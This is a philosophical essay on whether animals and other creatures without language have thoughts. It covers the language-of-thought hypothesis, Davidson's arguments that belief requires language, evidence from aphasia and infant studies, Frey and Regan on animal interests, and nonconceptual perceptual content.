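Creatures without a public language can't report their thoughts, so showing that those thoughts are systematic is harder. Porot and Mandelbaum describe a version of the argument based on learning instead, on which a creature that can learn that *a* stands in some relation to *b* can also learn that *b* stands in that relation to *a*. A rat that could learn to press a lever when a circle is above a square, but that no amount of training could teach to respond to a square above a circle, would count against this claim. As evidence of productivity, some researchers cite baboons, which track the ranks of families and individuals in their troop and can apparently fit a new member in at any point in the ranking. Porot and Mandelbaum call this evidence controversial.

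### Six properties of a language of thought

Even if all thinkers recombine their thoughts, the representations that carry those thoughts might not be like sentences. The markers on a map can also be recombined, and a map is not a sentence. Fodor's opponents in the 1980s often proposed neural networks with no structured representations, so it made sense for him to argue for structure in general. That argument no longer supports a language of thought over other structured formats, such as maps.

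In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) accept this point. They rely little on productivity and systematicity, and instead look for six more specific properties.

1. *Discrete constituents.* The representation has separate parts for separate features. Deleting "red" from "a red dog" leaves "a dog". In a colour photograph of a red dog, the patch that shows the colour also shows the shape, so one can't cut out the colour and keep the dog.
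2. *Role-filler independence.* An item stays the same whichever role it fills, and a role stays the same whichever item fills it. "Dogs" is the same word in "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", although the dogs do the chasing in only one of them.
3. *Predicate-argument structure.* Applying a predicate to an argument produces something true or false, as when "fly" and "pigs" produce "pigs fly". The vehicle must have this structure. A single unit in a neural network could represent that John smokes, but it would have no part for John.
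4. *Logical operators.* There are symbols that work like "not", "and", "or" and "if". Adding "not" to "the Nile is the longest river" gives a sentence that is true if the first is false and false if the first is true.
5. *Inferential promiscuity.* The representations are available for inference, automatically and without the help of a spoken language. For example, someone who thinks that the coffee has run out, and that they should stop at the shop if it has, may come to think that they should stop at the shop without any deliberate reasoning.
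6. *Abstract content.* A symbol can stand for bottles in general without representing any particular shape or colour, whereas a picture of a bottle has to show some shape.

A language of thought need not have all six properties, and other formats may have some of them. For instance, a mind could join two maps with an "or" to represent that one map or the other is accurate, even though neither map contains a predicate. Maps alone have difficulty expressing "or", and this would solve the problem only by adding a symbol that isn't part of any map. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that the six properties will tend to occur together, so finding some of them in a system makes the others more likely. They also drop Fodor's assumption that the inner language is fixed at birth, and allow that one mind may contain several such languages.

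Some evidence for the fifth property comes from studies of people judging arguments. Porot and Mandelbaum report that people are slower to recognise that a conclusion is false when it follows from the premises than when it doesn't. The effect persists when experimenters tell participants to ignore the logic and judge only whether the conclusion is believable, and when participants are doing another task at the same time. People seem to register whether an argument is valid even when doing so doesn't help them.

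### Keeping track of objects

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues rely heavily on evidence from visual perception, where one might expect pictures rather than sentences. Their main example is the *object file*, a temporary record that the visual system keeps of an object as it moves.

In one standard experiment, people watch items move around a screen and try to keep track of a few of them. They can do this while the items' colours and shapes change, and even when they have forgotten those features entirely. The representation of an object must therefore be separable from the representations of its features. People may also remember one feature of an object but forget another, such as whether a book was open or closed but not its colour, and they sometimes attribute a feature of one object to another. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take these errors as evidence of role-filler independence, since the representation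 of a feature stays intact when it is assigned to a different object.

A second type of experiment tests how abstract the records are. Two objects on a screen each briefly show a picture or word. The pictures or words vanish, the objects move, and a new item appears on one of them. People identify this item faster if it matches what the same object showed before. Robert Gordon and David Irwin found that this advantage remains when the first item is a picture of an apple and the second is the word "apple". In related experiments, they found no such advantage for items that are merely associated, such as bread and butter. The object file seems to include the category *apple*, not just a particular look.

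Relations between objects show a similar pattern. Alon Hafri and colleagues had people search for a particular scene, such as a phone in a cup. They were more likely to respond by mistake to an egg in a pan than to a book on a table, even though an egg in a pan looks little like a phone in a cup.

These results are good evidence for separate parts and for abstract content. The case for subject and predicate is less direct. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues point out that when an object passes behind a screen, the visual system treats what comes out as the same object only if it appears at a suitable place and time, whereas a change of colour often makes no difference. They compare this to the sentence "That spherical object is red", in which "spherical" helps to pick out the object and "red" only describes it. But a spreadsheet row could do the same, with one cell identifying the object and others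 listing its features. The contents of a cell could also be lost or copied into the wrong row. If such a row counts as a sentence, object files probably do too, but it is a simpler sentence than Fodor needed for the argument from inference. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has tested whether object files contain logical operators.

The philosopher Ned Block objects that perception represents objects in a picture-like way, and that sentence-like object files belong to visual working memory, which holds information after the eyes have taken it in. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that the same object files support plainly visual tasks such as tracking. They add that their main claim would hold even if Block were right, because visual working memory would still use a sentence-like format.

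Fei Xu's objection concerns creatures without language. In experiments by Xu and Carey, infants saw a duck emerge from behind a screen and go back, and then a ball do the same. Twelve-month-olds expected to find two objects behind the screen, but ten-month-olds did not. Infants hear many words for kinds of things during their first year, so Xu suggests that their representations may get a sentence-like format from learning words. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite a later experiment in which four-month-olds succeeded after seeing what the objects were for, which suggests that younger infants may have the concepts but fail to use them. However, they concede that the evidence about ordinary categories before 12 months isn't decisive.

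### Does human thought have the six properties?

In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) argues that at least three of the six properties fit human thought poorly. Lupyan says the case for discrete constituents relies on examples from language, and even there the parts are less obvious than literate people assume. Children who can't read are unable to count the words in a spoken sentence, unlike children who can. This would be surprising if each word corresponded to a separate part of a thought.

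Lupyan cites an experiment on role-filler independence in which people had to sort scenes by who was acting and who was being acted on. About 40 per cent failed to discover the rule in the time available. Those who succeeded applied it more readily to typical agents and to scenes like those they had trained on, whereas a fully independent role should be the same whoever fills it.

The dispute about logical operators is partly about an experiment in which Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman taught adults invented words with logically complex meanings. A "wudsy", for instance, might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. They compared the participants' answers with those of several computer models. Models that classified new objects by their similarity to earlier examples matched the answers poorly. Models with built-in counterparts of "and", "or", "not" and "if"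 matched them better, and those that also had "all" and "some" matched them best. Lupyan replies that the coloured shapes were easy to name, and that people do much worse when the features are hard to put into words. Even with simple materials, they struggle with rules such as "blue or square but not both". Children under about five find even the simplest logical categories hard to learn. Piantadosi has since argued that "and" and "or" could themselves be learned.

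Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that many errors in reasoning come from how the mind stores and uses beliefs, not from the format of the beliefs. This is possible, since a calculator with too little memory will fail at long sums even if it represents numbers correctly. But if any failure can be blamed on something other than format, failures can't count against the hypothesis, and it becomes harder to see why successes should count in its favour. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues recognise this problem when they discuss infants, saying that appealing to such limits is unhelpful unless one specifies them and the experiments that might overcome them. The same standard should apply to adults who fail to learn a rule.

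The philosophers Adina Roskies and Colin Allen regard the hypothesis as one useful source of models among others, and they doubt that a model's success shows how the brain works. For example, a model that calculates probabilities by an exact formula may predict what people do even if their brains only approximate the result by other means. Roskies and Allen also think the six properties are loose enough to fit almost anything. Their example is the *feature map*, which represents where a feature such as a colour or shape occurs in the visual field and is not much like language. Hartshorne and colleagues, who are more sympathetic, accept that sentence-like representations play a part in thought but say we can't understand them in isolation from the mind's other representations.

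In reply to the first point, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues, who devised a code for describing geometrical shapes. The length of a shape's description in the code predicted how long people took to memorise the shape and later to recognise it. This is better evidence about what happens in the head than a match between answers alone, though another code might give similar lengths. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also deny that feature maps have any of the six properties, and point out that their claim about object files could have turned out to be false. Researchers once thought that visual memory stored an object's features as a single unit. If the features had always faded together, there would have been no sign of separate parts.

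That answers the charge that the claim is empty, at least for object files. But Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say they don't know whether the six properties make something a language of thought or are only symptoms of some deeper mechanism. Until someone settles this, a system with three of the six will be hard to classify.

### Digital and nondigital versions

In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two hypotheses. He does not object to the representational hypothesis, that thought uses structured representations, but he rejects the computational hypothesis, that thinking consists of computation on symbols. He believes that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues have defended only the representational hypothesis. They reply that combining representations and drawing inferences from them are already forms of computation,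 whatever smaller steps the brain uses to carry them out.

*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (Piccinini, 2025) distinguishes the claims more finely. The weakest is that some mental states represent things in a language-like way. A stronger one adds that the brain processes these states by some kind of computation. The *classical* version, which is Fodor's, adds that the representations and computations are digital, and the *nonclassical* version adds that they are not. A digit here is a state of one of finitely many types that the system can reliably tell apart, and digits can form strings with a definite order. A language doesn't have to be digital, since the strokes of joined-up handwriting aren't digits but can express the same sentence as typed letters, which are. Sorting things into categories doesn't require digits either. An animal switches sharply from walking to running,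 but the neural activity behind the switch may still vary by degrees.

Piccinini rejects the inference from productivity or systematicity to a classical language of thought. Such arguments show at most that a classical system can explain some ability and that a particular rival can't, but a different nonclassical system might still explain it. Because the brain has a finite memory, it is equivalent in behaviour to a very large machine with a fixed number of possible states. There are many ways to build such a machine, some digital and some not, so we have to examine the brain to find out which kind it is.

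Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that facts about neurons could show only how the brain implements its symbols, just as facts about silicon show how a computer implements its program. Piccinini replies that this overlooks a level between the program and the silicon, the arrangement of working parts. Engineers can build logic gates, the basic components of a digital computer, from vacuum tubes or transistors, but a machine without logic gates can't be an ordinary digital computer or run a digital computer's programs. By the same reasoning, a brain can run a classical language of thought only if it has parts that can store and process strings of digits. Piccinini argues that it has no such parts, since neural signals are typically graded, and concludes that neuroscience rules out the classical version.

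A defender of Fodor might answer that graded activity could still add up to a digital system at a higher level, as when one computer simulates another. Piccinini responds that such a simulation needs stored instructions and numbered memory locations, which brains lack. This deals with simulation in the engineer's sense, but a looser version of the objection remains. The voltages in a computer chip are also graded, and the chip is digital because its circuits push each voltage towards one of two levels. Large groups of neurons might similarly settle into a limited number of stable patterns, so graded signals in single neurons are not enough to rule out a digital system at a higher level. To defend the classical version, someone would have to show that the groups settle into these patterns reliably and that the brain can string the patterns together in a definite order.

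Piccinini accepts a nonclassical language of thought, but mainly on the evidence of human speech. To understand an ambiguous sentence such as "visiting relatives can be boring", a listener has to represent a structure that the sounds don't determine, and researchers have found neural activity that mirrors some of the structure of the sentences people hear and produce. The version Piccinini considers well supported is therefore close to the idea that people think partly in the representations they use for language. This claim is much narrower than Fodor's. It is compatible with an innate inner language, on which Piccinini remains neutral, but it gives no particular reason to attribute an inner language to baboons or bees.

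### What follows from each premise

If the productivity premises are true, human thought has vehicles with parts, and rules for combining those parts repeatedly. It doesn't follow that the parts are subjects and predicates, because a family tree, which has neither, can also grow without limit by repeating one step.

The systematicity premises support the view that thoughts have parts that make the same contribution wherever they occur, and that thoughts distinguish roles, such as who calls and who is called. This rules out a mind with a separate switch for every thought, but many kinds of representation, including some maps, could have such parts and distinguish such roles.

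The argument from inference comes closest to establishing a sentence-like format, because its third premise requires a counterpart of "and" along with an operation that treats every pair of thoughts the same way. It also has the most demanding first premise, which is plausible for adult humans, despite their mistakes, but needs separate evidence for each animal species.

If all the premises are true of human beings, then people do some of their thinking in a sentence-like medium, which need not be digital or derived from a public language. It doesn't follow that they do all of it there, and Fodor himself allowed for images. The arguments for sentence-like vehicles rest on the ability to recombine thoughts and draw logical inferences, so they don't show that a creature with neither ability lacks states with content. A bumblebee, for example, might have neither ability and could still be wrong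 about where its hive is.

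## The case that only speakers of a language have thoughts

In *Thoughtless brutes* (1972), the philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak tree, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Malcolm argued that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost certainly be right. The dog seems to have made the same sort of mistake as the bumblebees that searched for their hive where it no longer was.

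Malcolm thought language makes some difference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, he held that a dog can think that the cat is in the tree but can't entertain the thought that the cat is in the tree.

Davidson, in *Rational animals*, argued that only creatures with a language have thoughts. Glock, in *Animal Minds*, calls this kind of view *lingualism* and limits the term to public languages, so Fodor's inner language doesn't count. Davidson held that a creature has no beliefs, desires or intentions unless it can express many of its thoughts and interpret the speech of others. He did not claim that thinking is silent talking, or that every thought needs a sentence to express it.

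### Which tree does the dog have in mind?

The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight. Davidson asks whether the dog also thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or that it went up the same tree as last time. He builds an argument on how hard it is to make sense of these questions.

1. Belief reports are sensitive to how a thing is described. Lois Lane believes that Superman is a hero but may not believe that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man.
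2. Nothing in a dog's behaviour settles which descriptions of the tree belong in a report of what it believes.
3. So it is doubtful that such reports attribute beliefs to the dog.

Armstrong replied that reports about animals usually identify the thing a belief is about and leave open how the animal thinks of it. "The dog thinks, of that oak, that the cat went up it" remains true if we replace "that oak" with "the oldest tree in sight". Davidson anticipated this reply and answered that the dog must still pick out the tree in some way, and he asked what that way could be.

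Experiments could help to answer that: someone could rub the cat's scent on another trunk, or screen off the oak, and see where the dog goes. In *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures*, Bermúdez (2003) agrees that explaining an animal's behaviour requires specifying both which situation it represents and how it apprehends that situation, and he tries to give researchers a workable method for doing so. Whether English has words for how the dog apprehends the tree is a separate problem.

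A related argument starts from the claim that beliefs come in large networks.

1. Nobody can believe that something is a tree without many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water, have leaves or needles, and burn. There is no fixed list, but there must be a good number.
2. Without speech, we have no idea how to tell whether a dog has beliefs like these.
3. So attributing even one belief about a tree to the dog is shaky.

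Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no two people share all their background beliefs, so this kind of theory would imply that no two people ever have beliefs about the same thing. The objection seems hasty, because the argument requires a rich stock of beliefs, not an identical one. A better reply is that the dog may have its own network of beliefs. It may expect the thing in front of it to be solid, to stay where it is and to be climbable by cats but not by dogs, and its behaviour could reveal these expectations. The dog's concept would then differ from the human concept *tree*, but the dog could still have a belief about the oak.

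Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, points out a gap in arguments of this type. Even if beliefs and language share a feature, such as definite content or sensitivity to description, it follows that beliefs require language only if nothing except language has that feature. Even then, the language could be an inner one, so animals that never speak might still have beliefs. Roskies adds that evidence can be good without being decisive. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease, even though some people have one without the other. Sensible, predictable behaviour could be evidence of belief in the same way, and Davidson would presumably accept it from a human who happened to stay silent.

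Davidson regarded neither argument as a proof. He thought they suggested only that there can't be *much* thought without language. He also admitted that attributing beliefs and desires to dogs and frogs explains their behaviour quite successfully, and that we have no practical alternative. In reply, he compared these explanations to one we might give of a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knew nothing about missiles might reasonably suppose that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, but they would be wrong, and someone who knew that engineers had designed it for that purpose would have a better explanation. The comparison is weak, as he partly conceded, because animals behave far more like people than missiles do and we often lack a better explanation of what they do. To show that a dog, like the missile, has no beliefs or desires, he needed to identify something that thought requires and only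 language can supply.

### The concept of belief

Davidson's candidate was the concept of belief itself.

1. A creature with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has a language.
4. So a creature with any propositional attitudes has a language.

Davidson uses an example about surprise to support the claim that believers have the concept of belief. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. A creature without beliefs could be startled, but to be surprised he must notice a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. He must therefore believe that his earlier belief was false, which requires the concept of belief. Davidson argues that anyone with a general stock of beliefs is liable to be surprised in this way.

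The claim that the concept of belief requires language has less support. Beliefs can be true or false, so a creature with the concept of belief must grasp that the world is independent of what anyone believes. Two people who talk about the same object grasp this, because each understands that the other may be right or wrong about it. Davidson admits he can't show that communication is the only route to this understanding, and offers an analogy instead. A person bolted to the ground could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance. If she could move, she could take a second bearing and work out the distance. Similarly, he suggests, a creature gets the idea of an objective world by comparing its view of an object with another creature's, and language provides the baseline between them.

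Roskies responds that "the concept of belief" can be read weakly, as an understanding that things can differ from how one takes them to be. The coin example suggests this reading, and there is evidence that creatures without language have this understanding. In experiments by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants saw two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer when events violate their expectations. Roskies concludes that infants and monkeys register a mismatch between the world and their representation of it, and that they trust their senses over the representation.

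On a strong reading, having the concept of belief means being able to attribute false beliefs to others. Psychologists usually test this with a story in which someone puts an object away and leaves the room, and someone else then moves it. Most children under about four say that the first person will look for it in the new place. Yet children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be strange to deny that they have beliefs. Belief therefore doesn't require the strong concept. Some researchers think, based on where infants look, that they already understand false beliefs at fifteen months. This is disputed, but if it is true, the strong concept doesn't require much language.

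An intermediate reading requires a creature to attribute some mental states to others, but not necessarily false beliefs. Brian Hare and colleagues found that low-ranking chimpanzees went for food when a dominant chimpanzee couldn't see it, which suggests that they keep track of what others see. Roskies grants that there is no compelling evidence that animals attribute *beliefs* to each other, and that doing so might require language. But Davidson never explains why a creature would need to attribute beliefs to others in order to believe that a cat is in a tree.

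Roskies suggests that the argument seems persuasive because a reader can accept each premise by taking the same phrase in a different sense. Believers plausibly need the weak concept, and the strong concept plausibly requires language, but the argument is valid only if the phrase means the same thing in both premises.

The infant experiments are less decisive than Roskies makes them sound. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Carruthers holds that surprise needs only a mechanism that detects a conflict between two contents, such as *there is a coin in the pocket* and *there is no coin in the pocket*. The mechanism widens the eyes and directs attention to the pocket without any belief about a belief. If that is what happens in infants, their longer looks don't show that they grasp even the weak concept. But this doesn't help Davidson, because if creatures can notice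 and correct their errors without thinking about their beliefs, surprise gives no reason to suppose that believers need the concept of belief. The bumblebees, for example, could have shifted to the hive's true position without judging that their old memory was false.

Davidson could insist that states corrected in this way are not beliefs. He applies a similar standard to Arthur, a superdog imagined by the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur hatches alone on Earth and has no language. When a piece of metal refuses to bend under his hammer, he paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much hotter fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs, but thinks that Weiss, in his choice of words, assumes what he should prove. That is a reasonable complaint about one story, but if no behaviour short of speech could ever count as surprise, the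 appeal to surprise adds nothing to the claim that belief requires speech.

The analogy with taking bearings has problems of its own. Roskies sees no reason why the two creatures must talk, since they could also interact with an object by acting on it together. And the comparison was supposed to supply the idea of an external world, but a creature must already take another to be part of that world before the two can compare observations.

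### Thoughts about thoughts

Bermúdez defends a narrower role for language. He thinks that animals have beliefs and desires and can reason in simple ways, but that they can't think about thoughts. In *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation* (2026), he maintains that we can think about thoughts only as expressed in language. On this view a dog can believe that the cat is in the oak, but it can't consider whether its evidence supports that belief, or attribute a belief about the oak to another dog. Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, set out his argument in nine steps, which reduce to these:

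1. To think about a thought in the relevant sense is to make it a conscious object of attention.
2. The thought must therefore have a conscious vehicle, and the only candidates are images and sentences.
3. The vehicle must reveal how the thought is built from its parts.
4. Images don't reveal this. Sentences in a language of thought would, but they are not conscious.
5. So the vehicle must be a sentence of a public language, whether spoken, written or rehearsed in inner speech.

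Bermúdez illustrates the third step with someone who thinks that a church is to the left of a Chinese restaurant. We can picture how the street looks to this person, but when we attribute the thought to them, we credit them with abilities that meet Evans's generality constraint, such as the ability to think about the church. The sentence, unlike the picture, has a separate part for each ability.

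One objection is that images can support reasoning too. Suppose that Jan is taller than Júlia and Júlia is taller than Mia. Bernués and Jorba suggest that someone could check that Jan must be taller than Mia by picturing the three in a row. Bermúdez can naturally answer that this person is thinking about three people and their heights, not about whether one thought follows from two others. This answer protects his thesis but makes it more modest, because much of what people ordinarily call checking an argument may be reasoning about the world.

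Bernués and Jorba also cite an experiment in which children between four and six learned a made-up category, "blicket", pointed out the blickets among some toys and said how sure they were. They became less sure after an expert disagreed with them, and the four-year-olds did this as much as the six-year-olds, although inner speech is thought to develop only at six or seven. In another experiment, adults judged whether conclusions followed from premises while repeating a counting sequence aloud, which makes inner speech difficult. They did no worse than other people and were faster.

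The second result is weaker evidence against Bermúdez than it looks, because the experimenters supplied the arguments in words. Bermúdez allows that a person can think about a thought by attending to a public sentence, so these participants had what his theory requires. A study by Baudouin Forgeot d'Arc and Franck Ramus avoids this problem by using silent cartoons. Adults watched the cartoons and chose the most plausible ending while repeating a stream of words they heard through headphones. Their scores fell somewhat, but they could still work out what a character falsely believed.

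Bermúdez's general reply to such findings is that each kind of thinking about thoughts has a more primitive counterpart that doesn't need language, and he suspects that many experiments test the counterpart. For example, an animal may keep track of what another animal *sees* without representing what it *believes*. This plausibly explains the chimpanzees and the hidden food, but it is harder to apply to the cartoons, because Bermúdez himself counts false-belief tasks as tests of attributing beliefs. In *In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts*, Lurz (2007) argues that if Bermúdez's argument is read in the way that would threaten research on animals, a parallel argument would seem to disprove Bermúdez's own view that animals can think about simple conditional states of affairs.

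### Reasoning after the loss of language

Repeating words interferes with language for a few minutes, but brain damage can permanently remove most of it. Some people with severe *aphasia*, usually caused by a stroke in the left half of the brain, cannot produce or understand sentences but still reason well.

In *Agrammatic but Numerate* (2005), Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with extensive damage to the left hemisphere. The men could not reliably understand sentences such as "dogs chase cats", in which only word order shows who does what to whom. But they could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and they respected the order of the numbers in subtraction even when the answer was negative. They also solved problems with brackets, where working from left to right can give the wrong answer. For example, 6 − (2 × 3) is 0, but working from left to right gives 12. They had more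 trouble with number words than with digits, as one would expect if their difficulty was with language.

In an earlier study, Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) gave false-belief tasks to a man with a similarly severe loss of grammar, and he did well. He could judge what someone would wrongly expect to find in a container, although he couldn't have understood a sentence like "she thinks that there are sweets in the tube". This counts against the view that people attribute beliefs by constructing that-clauses in their heads.

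Brain imaging also suggests that some thinking does not use language. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues study the *language network*, a group of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. They locate it separately in each participant by finding the areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain* (2011), by Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher, reports that these areas responded little or not at all when the same participants did arithmetic, held information in memory or listened to music, among other tasks. *Evidence from Formal Logical Reasoning Reveals that the Language of Thought is not Natural Language* (2025), by Hope Kean and colleagues, extends this finding to logic. Healthy adults solved logical problems without engaging the network, and people with severe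 aphasia could solve them too.

In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021), Anna Ivanova and colleagues found that the network does respond when people judge whether a pictured event is plausible, though less than it responds to sentences. They then gave the task to two people with severe aphasia, who did well with the pictures and badly with matching sentences. Activity in a brain area during a task therefore does not establish that the task depends on that area.

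Many people with aphasia do reason poorly. Juliana Baldo and colleagues (2005), in *Is problem solving dependent on language?*, found that stroke patients with worse language also did worse at discovering the rule for sorting a set of cards. However, strokes often damage neighbouring brain areas, which could impair both language and reasoning. A few cases of people who reason well with almost no grammar can outweigh this correlation, because they show that the abilities tested don't depend on sentences. Language may still help with other problems.

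In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson conclude from evidence of this kind that language is not needed for any of the forms of thought tested so far. This is a strong case against the idea that adults reason *in* English or another public language, but Davidson never held that idea, and the case against him is much weaker. The patients had spoken and interpreted others for decades before they fell ill, and he could say that this is how they came to have thoughts.

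Evidence about people who grew up with little language is more relevant to that reply. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf adults who as children had been in the first group to develop Nicaraguan Sign Language. These adults had few signs for mental states and did poorly on false-belief tasks that used pictures. Two years later they had learned more of those signs, and their scores had risen. Language seems to help people acquire the strong concept of belief, much as Davidson supposed. But the signers held jobs, had friends and talked about their lives before they could pass the tests, and nobody would say they had no beliefs.

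None of this counts against Fodor, who would expect the inner language to survive the loss of English, and the men who handled brackets correctly were clearly sensitive to some kind of structure. Piantadosi himself favours a language of thought. The findings are harder to explain on Piccinini's version, which rests mainly on the representations people use for speech. If reasoning continues when those representations are badly damaged, it must depend on something else, though the experiments don't show whether that has a sentence-like format.

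### From sentences to interests

Davidson drew no harsh moral from his view. He saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts or language, and if anything the contrary. The philosopher R. G. Frey did draw a moral conclusion, in *Interests and Rights* (1980). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a creature with interests can have moral rights, and to have interests in the relevant sense it must have desires.
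2. Desires depend on beliefs. A collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible must believe that his collection lacks one.
3. What the collector believes is that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true.
4. A creature without language can't believe that a sentence is true.
5. So animals have no beliefs, no desires and no interests of the relevant kind, and therefore no moral rights.

Frey accepted that the same reasoning applies to human infants. Tom Regan replied in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that if infants had no beliefs, they could never learn to speak. When a parent holds up a ball and says "ball", the child has to connect the sound with the object, which Regan thought requires beliefs about what the parent is referring to. Those beliefs can't consist in accepting sentences that the child doesn't yet understand. The reply resembles Fodor's argument about learning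 the word "cat", but it requires only beliefs that come before speech, not an inner language.

Regan also distinguished two kinds of interest. An individual has a *preference-interest* in whatever it wants and a *welfare-interest* in whatever is good for it. Frey noticed a similar ambiguity and thought that having the second kind of interest proved too little, since oil is good for a tractor. Regan's answer depends on the claim that an animal, unlike a tractor, has a life that can go well or badly from its own point of view.

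Frey's argument goes wrong in its third step, where Frey mistakes the sentence we use to report the collector's belief for the thing the collector believes. The collector's belief is about a shelf of books, whereas a belief that a sentence is true is about words. The mistake resembles the inference from that-clauses to sentences in the head, but Frey makes the sentence the object of the belief instead of its vehicle.

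A person can hold either belief without the other. A German collector who knows no English can believe that his collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible without having any view about the English sentence. Someone who thinks that "lacks" means "contains" can believe that the English sentence is true while believing that there is a Gutenberg Bible on the shelf. The third step also leads to a regress. Believing that a sentence is true is a belief, so on Frey's account it must consist in believing that a second sentence, which says that the first is true, is true. That belief requires a third sentence, and so on without end, so a speaker could never come to believe anything.

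A defender of Frey could drop the step about sentences and use Davidson's argument that animals lack beliefs. The case against animal interests would then depend on the premise that believers must have the concept of belief, which the coin example does little to support. The defender would also still have to explain why a creature needs a belief to have an interest in avoiding pain. Frey did not deny that animals can suffer, and it seems to matter that someone frees a dog whose paw is caught in a trap, even if the dog has no view about any sentence.

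## Perceptual content without concepts

When Malcolm's dog barked up the oak, it could presumably see the tree. Davidson asked how the dog thinks of that tree if it lacks the human concept *tree*. Many philosophers of perception would reply that the dog can see a tall brown thing a few metres ahead without having the concepts *tall*, *brown* or *metre*. On their view, a perceptual state can have *nonconceptual* content, meaning that it can represent the world to a creature that lacks the concepts we use to say what the state represents.

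Evans introduced the term "nonconceptual content" in 1982, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) explains it by a contrast with belief. Many philosophers hold that a report of what someone believes should use only concepts that the believer has. This rule rests on the assumptions that a report of someone's state should be faithful to how she apprehends the world, and that how she apprehends it depends on her concepts. Defenders of nonconceptual content accept the first assumption but reject the second, at least for perception.

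### Seeing more shades than one has concepts for

Evans doubted that people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. A customer in a paint shop might compare two cards, red 27 and red 29, and see that they differ slightly. Asked about either card alone, she would say only that it was red. Her experience of each card is accurate only if the card has a specific shade, and she has no concept of that shade. So her experience has content that her concepts can't capture.

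The same seems true of shapes and distances. Peacocke points out that a person sees a gate as a definite distance away without seeing it as a particular number of feet or metres away.

Peacocke also worked out how to specify such contents. For every point around the perceiver that she can visually tell apart from its neighbours, the theorist states whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation. Many ways of filling the space around her fit this description, and her experience is correct if the space is actually filled in one of these ways. She can have the experience without having the concepts, such as *saturation*, that the theorist needs to write the description.

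This account does not distinguish between seeing a square standing on one corner as a tilted square and seeing it as an upright diamond, because exactly the same surroundings would make both experiences correct. Peacocke therefore added a second layer of content, which includes properties such as symmetry. A person can perceive symmetry without having the concept of it. Someone who sees the figure as a square perceives its symmetry about lines through the middles of its sides, while someone who sees it as a diamond perceives its symmetry about lines through its corners.

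John McDowell replied that the customer does have concepts that are fine-grained enough. She can look at a card and think "that shade", and this concept is as specific as her experience because it picks out the shade she sees.

The usual rejoinder is that people can discriminate more shades than they can remember. McDowell agrees that a concept must outlast the experience, at least briefly, so that the customer can use it in later thoughts. But if the assistant took both cards away and brought one back, the customer might well be unable to say which it was. She would then have seen a specific shade without gaining any lasting ability to think about it. Some of McDowell's allies, including Bill Brewer, have considered weakening the memory requirement. "That shade" could then still express a concept, but an ability that ends when the card is removed is of little use in reasoning, and usefulness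 in reasoning was much of the reason for calling something a concept.

Heck also objects that the customer can think "that shade" only because she sees the shade. If seeing the shade explains her having the concept, it can't consist in using the concept. Brewer answers that seeing the shade is having a state whose content includes the concept, so neither explains the other. Even if Brewer is right, McDowell's reply establishes only that people can bring everything they see under concepts, and McDowell needs the stronger claim that they couldn't see it without doing so.

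McDowell's main argument for the stronger claim is that perceptions give people reasons for their beliefs, and only states with conceptual content can do this. Heck and others respond that an experience can support or conflict with a belief as long as the experience has correctness conditions. Brewer objects that the person must also appreciate her experience as a reason. This seems a fair demand on someone defending a belief in an argument, but it is much less plausible for a dog that sees a cat and chases it.

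### Animals and infants

Peacocke came to think that animals and infants provide the most important argument for nonconceptual content. They seem to see a brown tree in green grass much as human adults do. If they lack the concepts *brown* and *tree*, their perceptions have nonconceptual content, and the content of adults' similar perceptions is at least partly nonconceptual too.

The argument depends on what it takes to have a concept. A dog has the concept *tree* if it needs only to distinguish trees from other things, but it has no concepts if it must be able to justify its judgements in words, as McDowell's view suggests. Evans's generality constraint sets an intermediate standard, requiring abilities that recombine freely. In an experiment by Renée Baillargeon, infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees until they lost interest. They looked longer when the screen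 then appeared to swing through a solid object behind it. The infants evidently expected the hidden object to block the screen. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke credits infants like these with a concept of an object. But if the expectation belongs to a specialised system whose results they can't use in other kinds of thinking, it doesn't meet Evans's constraint.

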